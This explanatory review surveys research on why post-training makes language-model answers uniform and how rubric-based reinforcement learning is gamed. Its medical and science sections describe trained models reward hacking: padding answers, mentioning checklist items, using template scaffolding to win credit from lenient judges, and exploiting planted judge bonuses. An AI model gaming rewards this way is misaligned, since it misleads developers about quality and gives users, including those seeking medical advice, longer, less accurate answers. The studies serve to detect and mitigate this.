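| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
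|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues emphasize that the first column is already high, before any preference or reward has entered the training. The ranking of requests by how uniform their answers were also hardly changed after SFT. But DPO had a larger effect than the modest shift they describe. It removed about a third of the distance that remained between answers in the two Tülu models, and about an eighth to a sixth in the Olmo models. Reinforcement learning again changed almost nothing, though the researchers noticed more formatting, such as bold type, in sample answers after that stage, which embeddings would largely fail to capture.

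The table has no column for the base model, so high values in the first column can't by themselves show where the similarity came from. A fair comparison is hard to set up because base models continue a text instead of following a request. The team therefore had the models write a metaphor about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, a narrow task that a base model can also do.

### Thirty examples of a format

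In the main experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 requests for metaphors. All 30 answers had the form "[topic] is a [something]". None concerned the five test topics or used the images models usually choose for those topics. The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

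The examples supplied a pattern but no content for these topics, yet the model had clear favorites. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. On average, the favorite image for a topic accounted for 39% of the answers. When the researchers instead taught the model a rarer pattern, "Like" followed by the image, the favorites were similar but less dominant.

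The experiment shows that a little instruction tuning is enough to bring out a strong preference. It is weaker evidence that the pattern alone caused the preference, because the other 950 examples also trained the model to behave like an assistant.

Next, the team added one example per topic containing a particular image. If the image was already the most common, it rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. If it had been the sixth most common, it reached only 1–12%. Food images that the model would never have produced otherwise, such as time as a sandwich, still did not appear. The team concluded that fine-tuning can amplify a convergence but not introduce one.

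The model adopted the sandwich metaphor after seeing five to seven copies of it in the training data. Real fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, and a habit such as opening with a compliment could occur in thousands of them. For templates, the difference between how the model learned form and content matters more. One example rarely taught it a new idea, but thirty examples were enough to teach it a new sentence pattern, including the unusual one beginning with "Like".

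### Favorites in the base model

To check whether models favor certain metaphors before any fine-tuning, Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models. A plain prompt, stating only that a metaphor about time follows, gave varied results, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put the chatbot-style phrase "Sure! Happy to help" before the prompt, 87% of Llama's metaphors used a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen3 8B's used a thief. The phrase narrowed the results even though no one had trained these models to follow instructions with the metaphor examples.

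This result and the Olmo measurements are compatible. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including a helpful assistant. Suppose 10% of its responses to a plain prompt are in the assistant's style, and 87% of the metaphors for time in that style use a river, compared with 10% in all other styles. About 18% of all its metaphors then use a river. If fine-tuning makes the model always write in the assistant's style, that share rises to 87%, even though the model has learned nothing new about time. In this example, post-training removes most of the variety a user would see, but the base model already gave the same narrow set of answers when it wrote as an assistant.

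It is unclear how far the second half of that account applies beyond metaphors. The experiments cover one task and five topics, with fine-tuning of only one base model. The favorite metaphors also changed with the prompt. When the prompt gave three conventional metaphors as examples, 82% of Llama's answers used a river. With three less conventional examples, 27% did, and the other answers used 26 different images. A preference "latent in the base model" also need not come from human writing, because pretraining data can include text in the style of existing chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed so little prompting.

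Rubric training starts with a model that already favors some forms. If it favors headings, for example, training with a rubric that merely tolerates them could still lead to many headings. Identifying the rubric's own effect therefore requires a comparison with the model just before rubric training.

### A preference for the familiar

Why would preference optimization strengthen favorites that a model already has? One explanation, put forward in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), is that the people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text. Suppose that this adds to an answer's reward a bonus equal to *α* times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy then becomes proportional to

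$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward without the bonus. Take two equally good answers whose odds under the starting model are three to one. With *α* equal to β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become nine to one. With *α* twice as large as β, they become 27 to one. A slight taste for the familiar would thus be enough to remove unusual answers that no annotator considers worse.

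This explanation assumes that annotators choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, which the stage-by-stage measurements don't test. The measurements do limit how much this bias can explain directly, because most of the loss in Think, and much of the similarity in the Tülu and Olmo models, was present before the preference stage. The bias could still have had an indirect effect through the fine-tuning data, which was filled with answers from teacher models that were themselves post-trained assistants. A student that copies those answers also copies any effect annotators' tastes had on them.

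Rubric criteria should leave less room for such a bias than an annotator's overall impression does, but a vague criterion such as "well-organized" still allows it.

### Which way the penalty points

The effect of a KL penalty on variety depends on its direction. The usual version, called reverse KL, averages over the answers that the trained policy writes. Forward KL averages over the answers that the starting model would have written:

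$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a model starts with half its answers in prose and half in lists. If training cuts prose to 1%, reverse KL is about 0.64 and forward KL about 1.61. If training cuts prose to 0.01%, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, which is also its limit if prose vanishes, while forward KL reaches 3.91 and grows without limit as prose approaches zero. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the reverse KL penalty for dropping prose entirely, but no finite reward can outweigh the forward KL penalty.

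*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from RubricHub's, compared forward and reverse KL on mathematics and on writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It reports that training with reverse KL left a model with one style of solution, while forward KL left it with several. This is the closest thing to a template experiment in work on verifiable rewards, but how to interpret it depends on whether the styles were equally accurate. If one style led to correct queries more often, the reward favored that style, just as the dice rubric favors headings, and losing the others was partly an improvement. The result shows that forward KL preserves more styles, but it doesn't prove that the styles reverse KL discards are just as good.

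Most of the team's evidence uses pass@16, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in sixteen attempts. This is a less direct sign of variety, based on the fact that a model gains little from more attempts if it always tries the same approach. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on SQL, tested on two benchmarks. Bird matches the training data, and Spider uses different databases. "Single answer" is the accuracy of the model's most probable answer.

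| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |

GRPO raised single-answer accuracy on Bird by 16 points and lowered pass@16 by 7. Forward and reverse KL did equally well on Bird, so among the databases, forward KL had an advantage only on the unfamiliar ones. Its advantage was larger still when Li and colleagues tested the SQL-trained models on mathematics problems. The average score there fell from about 60 to 48 after training with reverse KL but stayed at 61 with forward KL. This advantage looks more like preserving old skills than preserving several styles on one task.

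The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of forward KL, because the forward-KL method applies its penalty only to training problems the model can already solve and lets the model change freely on the rest. Some of the benefit may come from treating the two groups of problems differently.

A stronger reverse-KL penalty wasn't a practical alternative. The researchers set its strength at 0.01 because above 0.02 the model learned less than it did with a competing method that had no penalty. For the dice rubric, the optimal policy at 0.01 almost never writes prose. Developers who tune the penalty for accuracy can therefore set it so low that a small difference in score nearly eliminates a style.

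A penalty that protects variety can also lower single-answer accuracy. With a related penalty, this time applied to every training problem, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6, above the untrained model's score, but single-answer accuracy was 57.4, below that of plain GRPO.

### Models that agree on content and differ in form

The evidence above concerns variety within one model. To study similarity between models, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, with at least 30 answers per model to each prompt. They removed explicit instructions about style and format from the prompts, so the layout of each answer came from the model.

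They used 25 measures, partly because they doubted the embeddings that most earlier claims rely on. Eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning but only 0.14 with those for form, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Whether both answers used a list predicted the form ratings far better, with a correlation of 0.59.

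For each measure, Qiu and colleagues calculated the average distance between two answers from one model to the same prompt, between answers from two models to the same prompt, and between random answers to any prompts. They combined the three into a score:

$$N=\frac{D_{\mathrm{random}}-D_{\mathrm{inter}}}{D_{\mathrm{random}}-D_{\mathrm{intra}}}$$

A value of 1 means two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means they differ as much as random answers do.

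| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Any list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Any header | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Content was similar across models, but much of the presentation differed. The last four rows show features that are either present or absent. Two answers from the same model differed in whether they used headers 8% of the time, compared with 40% for two answers from different models. Openings such as "Great question" and closing offers of further help also varied more between models than within one.

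Models with rigid but different habits can produce this pattern. If one model ends 95% of its answers with an offer of help and another does so in 5%, two answers from the same model differ in this respect in only 9.5% of pairs, while answers from different models differ in about 90%. If a common rubric pushed both models to 95%, the figure for answers from different models would also fall to 9.5%.

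Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen of the models over time, using one release from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Answers from a single model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while differences between models grew on 14 of 21. Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of meaning showed a 10% increase in difference. Differences between models in stock closings rose by 169% and in stock openings by 85%. The 8% rise for headers was within the margin of error.

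Lists are the exception, with models' disagreement over whether to use one falling by 40%. This part of the supposed universal template may be spreading, but disagreement would also fall if models were all abandoning lists. The model families also changed in size and design over these years, and the researchers present the trends as descriptive only.

The embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, however, the models' headers, openings and closings grew more different. Many of these differences were already pronounced after SFT, so a model can acquire a recognizable style before it is trained with any reward.

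This makes "the chatbot template" a poor target for an experiment on rubrics. A fixed rubric could make one model's layout more uniform but less like its competitors' layouts, or it could make several models more alike if their developers happened to reward the same features.

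## Criteria that reward including things: medical and science experiments

An answer can meet nearly all the criteria in the dice rubric by adding something, such as an excluded number, a formula or a heading. Only the concision criterion requires leaving something out. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and an absence criterion rewards it for avoiding something, such as an error or a digression. If presence criteria carry most of a rubric's weight, longer answers should score higher, and so should answers in formats that hold many items, such as lists under headings.

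Four training studies from 2026 are relevant to this mechanism. They measure answer quality, answer length and, in one case, the spread of a format that the researchers planted. None measures how much a model's answers differ from one another, so their results are not evidence of lost diversity.

### The same answers, judged with and without the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. They used GRPO with a light KL penalty (β = 0.01) and ran the training twice in each domain, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but did not supply the training reward. The strong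 judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, and the weak one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Yang and colleagues also check a cheaper training judge against a stronger one.

Under the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the model's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required statement without stating it, or was on the right topic but didn't make the exact claim. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

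A stronger judge removed most of the false credit, but the answers still got worse in other respects. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with the base model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. There was a majority winner both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

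The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column shows the change when Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same trained model on HealthBench, whose prompts were not in the training data.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
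| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The judges without the rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but it means the reversal comes partly from the difference between two sets of instructions. All three models lowered their overall ratings, but they shared the prompt, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of its instructions. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where the base model won without the rubric on about 57% of the prompts that had a winner under both methods.

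### Where the extra points came from

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out. It is easy to list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer should contain, but much harder to list all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for what it should avoid carried 8.6%. The rest was unclassified.

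The table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training. The last column is the change multiplied by that kind's share of the weight, which is roughly how much it contributed to the total gain of 13.5 points.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
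| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.2 |

Most of the extra reward came from stating and listing more facts. The style group, which would most naturally include any demand for headings, supplied only about a twentieth of the gain. Even that share overstates the role of formatting, because the group also includes criteria such as using language a layperson can understand. If these answers did become more heavily formatted, it is more likely because formatting helped them hold more material, or helped the judge find it, than because the rubrics asked for it.

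Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model can satisfy style criteria with verbose, heavily formatted answers. In this run, answer length rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of factual claims also rose. They report no count of headings, lists or bold type, so it is unknown whether formatting increased.

They then tested whether these increases went together. For each prompt, they subtracted the average over eight stages of training so that differences in difficulty between prompts couldn't produce a correlation. Satisfaction of presence criteria correlated with length (0.53), while satisfaction of absence criteria had zero correlation with it. Presence satisfaction also rose with the number of claims (0.44) and incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were wrong. The longer answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

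These correlations don't show that presence criteria caused the growth in length. Length and presence scores rose over the same training steps, so anything else that changed steadily would correlate with both. Mahmoud and colleagues say they haven't established a cause, and they ran each configuration only once. They suggest reweighting the criteria or adding targeted penalties as a next step.

The HealthBench results can't replace that experiment. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria, and the researchers regard the smaller effects there as consistent with their account. But this balance can't explain why conciseness fell less on HealthBench prompts, because the model had been trained on RubricHub and the judges who rated its conciseness saw neither rubric.

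### What happens when criteria are added up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal but attributes it to the way rubrics combine their criteria. In a weighted sum, meeting trivial criteria can make up for missing a vital one. Suppose a medical rubric has thirty equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the user to call an ambulance. An answer that does this and meets ten minor criteria scores 11/30, while one that never mentions the ambulance but meets twelve minor criteria scores 12/30.

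The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps and measured two HealthBench scores, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage uses criteria written for each question, much like the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly makes an emergency referral. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these warns against a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care, so appropriateness is partly a measure of length by design.

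A test of the reward itself gives more direct evidence than the correlations above. Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward on a scale of 100. Naming a concrete item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by only 0.3. A harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test are no larger than noise. At least for this judge and these rubrics, mentioning an item is enough to raise the reward.

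Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when an answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, group *I<sub>k</sub>* with total weight *W<sub>k</sub>* contributes to the reward

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose three equally weighted criteria carry 30% of the reward, and the model meets two of them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Under a sum, always meeting the third instead of never meeting it adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under grouping, which gives the 30% only when all three are met, it adds 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.05, if the criteria are independent. If the model already meets each of the other two 95% of the time, it adds about 0.27. Grouping therefore gives almost no reward for an isolated mention but a large one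 for adding the last missing piece of a good answer. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

The next table compares ProRubric with the alternatives. Apart from the untrained model, each row averages three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
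|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, reweighted criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
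| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Combining the criteria differently recovered some of the lost appropriateness, but less than half. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about 32%. ProRubric recovered 38%, as did the single overall rating that Gunjal and colleagues had also tried. The pattern was similar in a model with 8 billion parameters.

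Changing the evaluating judge did not remove the loss. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores throughout but ranked the models in nearly the same order, and its appropriateness scores also fell by more than half. When the judges used no rubric, the untrained model still won in medicine, with 66% of decided comparisons under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 94% under GPT-5.6-luna.

The tests of length and the KL penalty are harder to interpret. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness, so the researchers conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". But those shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Appropriateness did recover at β = 0.04, when answers shrank to 4,100 characters. The researchers discount this result because the model had almost stopped learning, and its coverage was indeed only 1.8 points above the untrained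 model's. Combining ProRubric with β = 0.01 did better, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage with answers of 4,900 characters. The experiments show that a modest cut in length doesn't restore appropriateness, but longer answers may still reduce it.

Summing the criteria is only part of the explanation. The researchers also added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the criteria still summed, this recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did. The new criterion covers almost exactly what the physicians' criteria cover, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the gain may be specific to this test. Even so, the result supports the view of Mahmoud and colleagues that rubrics omit important faults. The two explanations are compatible, since an answer loses no points for a fault the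 rubric omits, and summing lets minor merits make up for a serious fault.

The row with reweighted criteria is the most relevant to templates. In that run, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave duplicates and formatting criteria zero weight, and penalized needless tests. Formatting criteria had made up 7.2% of the list. Answers were slightly longer than before and no more appropriate, so evidently they can become very long without an explicit demand for formatting. Nobody counted headings, so we can't tell whether they became rarer.

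The decline is also less clear outside medicine. On four general criteria that the researchers applied to every domain, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine but only 11.2 in science. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria instead of roughly 30, and merely naming an item earned nothing, but adding correct, unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points. Judges without a rubric disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 science comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 151 and the trained one in only 15. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and whether that makes them worse depends on how much a reader minds the extra length.

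### Some qualities fall while the total rises

This kind of trade-off may not show in the total score. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat, science and medical prompts and tracked parts of the score separately. For chat, they sorted the criteria into instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising over 600 steps while the communication style score stagnated. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which make up a third of the communication style weight, fell steadily.

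Xia and colleagues also removed from each category the part of its score that other categories could predict. After this adjustment, the scores for factual reliability and communication style trended downward. An adjusted score can fall even if the model meets as many criteria as before, so the conciseness result is more reliable. When they looked at the answers behind the decline, they found the model listing irrelevant or redundant content to satisfy more criteria.

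Their remedy is to standardize the scores in each category within a GRPO group, then average the categories with equal weight. Suppose half the answers in a group are long and half are short. The long ones score 0.8 on content and 0 on conciseness, and the short ones score 0.6 and 1. If content has 90% of the weight, the long answers get a higher total, 0.72 against 0.64. After standardization, the long answers score +1 on content and −1 on conciseness, and the short ones score the reverse. Both average 0, so the update favors neither.

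In the chat experiment, this method earned about as much total reward as ordinary training but produced shorter answers, with an average length of 4,496 instead of 5,180 at the last step. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chat answers in pairs, its average score over the last third of training was 72.5, compared with 67.4 for ordinary training and 64.8 for averaging the categories without standardizing them. The gain was smaller in medicine, where the categories were already more balanced.

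This remedy could work against variety in layout. A criterion that demands headings would probably fall under communication style, and giving that category an equal share could increase the criterion's influence. On the dice question, it would strengthen both the reward for concision and the reward for four headed sections. Xia and colleagues don't report on layout, so it's unclear which effect would be larger.

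### The judge's taste and the rubric's demand

A long or structured answer may score well because it contains what the rubric rewards, or because the judge gives such answers higher scores regardless of the rubric. Rewriting the rubric removes only the first cause.

A judge with a specific rubric can seem to favor length when it is rewarding the criteria that longer answers meet. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six judges score answers from several model writers. Within a single question, longer answers tended to meet more criteria and scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. But wordier writers who met no more criteria did not score higher overall. Those whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored 0.868, against 0.875 for those who used about 230.

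Judges that compare two answers directly can favor length for its own sake. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates this bias from a preference for completeness by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. A judge that recognizes quality should reject the incomplete answers without rewarding the filler. All five judges could recognize a complete answer, but three favored the padded versions, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude leaned slightly the other way, at −0.12.

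Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the judge's taste during training by planting it themselves. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. Another looked only for a chosen feature, and its verdict *b*, either 1 or 0, added a bonus:

$$r_{\text{training}}=r_{\text{rubric}}+\alpha\,b$$

Each bonus rewarded one of four features: a particular set of words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a specific structure. Because the bonus was separate from the rubric, it could make a feature spread even if no criterion asked for that feature. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, for eight runs in all. The main runs used α = 0.5.

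The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The planted structure became common in responses to the instruction-following prompts after about 300 steps but never did on HealthBench, where the researchers suspect it was too rare for the model to discover. A judge's preference can therefore spread a structure that the rubric doesn't reward, though it doesn't always. The model trained with the format bonus also followed instructions less well, scoring 27.3 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without any bonus.

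Features spread sooner if they were more closely associated with successful answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps as the ratio of the odds of finding the feature in successful answers to the odds in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following prompts, the planted words had a ratio of 1.09 and took hold at step 116, the structure had 0.86 and took hold at step 301, and self-praise had 0.53 and took hold at step 478. The order was the same in the HealthBench runs. One would expect this from GRPO, which reinforces everything in a successful answer together. If headings already tend to appear in complete answers, training would do little to counteract a judge's slight preference for them.

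The planted structure also spread slowly once it had taken hold. Its share among high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This was probably because the structure was hard to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, against 95% or more for the other features. Chat models produce ordinary headings and bulleted lists much more easily and already use them often, so a judge that favored them could probably spread them faster. But a natural preference may be far weaker than a bonus of 0.5, and these runs don't show how weak a preference the model can still learn.

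## Medical and science runs that ended in repeated headers, and random omission of criteria

Wang and colleagues had to add a bonus to the reward to make a planted structure spread through their model's answers. Yang and colleagues saw heavy formatting come to dominate answers without any bonus, in models trained on ordinary fixed rubrics for medical and science questions. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. As a remedy, they tried rubric dropout, which scores each answer on a random subset of its rubric's criteria that changes from step to step. The study therefore compares fixed and varied rubrics fairly directly, although it measures the quality of the answers much more carefully than their variety.

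### Two judges and a falling score

Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. The prompts came from the medical and science parts of RubricHub, where rubrics average about 30 criteria for medicine and 27 for science. GPT-4o-mini, the proxy judge, supplied the reward.

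Every 20 steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 difficult questions from HealthBench and 368 from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. These questions were not in the training data and had their own rubrics. GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge both marked the answers. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that had no part in the training.

With a fixed rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on the medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240. It then fell by about 3 points while the proxy score rose to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

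Yang and colleagues argue that a biased gold judge couldn't produce this pattern. A judge that is always ten points too strict lowers the whole curve by ten points without turning a rise into a fall. They acknowledge that this argument covers only a constant bias. A judge biased against long answers would deduct more points as the model's answers grew.

At step 600 of the science run, the proxy judge accepted 89.5% of the criteria, but the gold judge rejected almost half of those. In every run, the proxy judge rarely rejected criteria that the gold judge would accept.

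### What the late answers looked like

Yang and colleagues describe the late answers only briefly, calling them mostly "template scaffolding", which satisfies structural criteria but adds little content. In the science run, every late answer also ran to the length limit. They don't report how many headings an answer had, or whether answers to different questions had the same ones. They therefore document the fall in quality well and at least describe the change of style, but the claim that the answers became alike is based mainly on impression.

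A placeholder list earns points only if the judge accepts it. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with GPT-4o-mini as their weak judge, and false credit grew throughout those runs but stayed low under a stronger judge. The dropout study trained only with the weak judge, so it can't separate the effect of a fixed rubric from that of a lenient judge.

Li and colleagues trained on RubricHub with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and the ResearchQA score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 40.9 to 82.7. They report only final scores, and RubricHub contains many ResearchQA questions, which probably raised the final one. Even so, training on these fixed rubrics evidently doesn't have to end in collapse.

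The model went through the training prompts about 1.3 times in 600 steps, so one pass took roughly 460 steps. The gold scores started falling after peaks near steps 200 and 240, before the model had seen any prompt twice. The model must therefore have found something that worked on many prompts, rather than exploiting one prompt's unchanging list of criteria. It may have learned to satisfy generic criteria about clarity and organization, for example, or found a weakness in the judge.

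### Scoring each answer on part of the list

Rubric dropout takes its name from a standard technique for neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The new method applies the idea to criteria. Each time a prompt comes up, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers, and the judge checks each one against the whole rubric.
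2. A random draw removes a share *f* of the criteria, 30% or 50% in the main runs, but always leaves at least three. Developers can exempt safety criteria from removal.
3. The reward for each answer is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the model as usual.

All 16 answers are scored on the same remaining criteria. If criteria were omitted at random for each answer separately, two identical answers could receive different rewards, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other.

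For the dice question from RubricHub, randomly omitting criteria doesn't change the formatted answer's average lead over the plain one. Suppose dropout removes 8 of the 16 criteria and the rest count equally. An answer with headings and LaTeX meets every criterion, while the plain paragraph fails the two that require a particular format. Dropout removes both of these about 23% of the time, and the answers tie. It removes just one 53% of the time, which leaves the formatted answer 1/8 ahead, and neither 23% of the time, which leaves it 2/8 ahead. Its average lead is 0.125, the same as under the full rubric. With a KL penalty, a policy that maximized this average reward would use headings just as often as one trained on the fixed rubric.

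GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the result only slightly. If all the answers have perfect content, those with headings get the same advantage whether they score 1/8 or 2/8 higher than the others, and no advantage when the scores are equal. The average push toward headings is then 23% weaker.

### The same average with more noise

Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for any rubric. Let *s<sub>k,i</sub>* be 1 if answer *i* meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the share of the group that meets the criterion gives *δ<sub>k,i</sub>*, the amount by which the answer beats or trails its group on that criterion. Let *m<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the draw keeps the criterion and 0 if it removes it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is, up to a constant,

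$$u_i(m)=\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,\delta_{k,i}$$

Each *m<sub>k</sub>* equals 1 with probability 1 − *f*, so its average is 1 − *f* and its variance is *f*(1 − *f*). If the draws are independent, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)]=(1-f)\,u_i(\mathbf 1)\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i(m)]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>*(**1**) is the advantage under the full rubric. On average, dropout shrinks every answer's advantage by the same factor. A factor common to the whole group doesn't affect GRPO, so dropout only adds noise.

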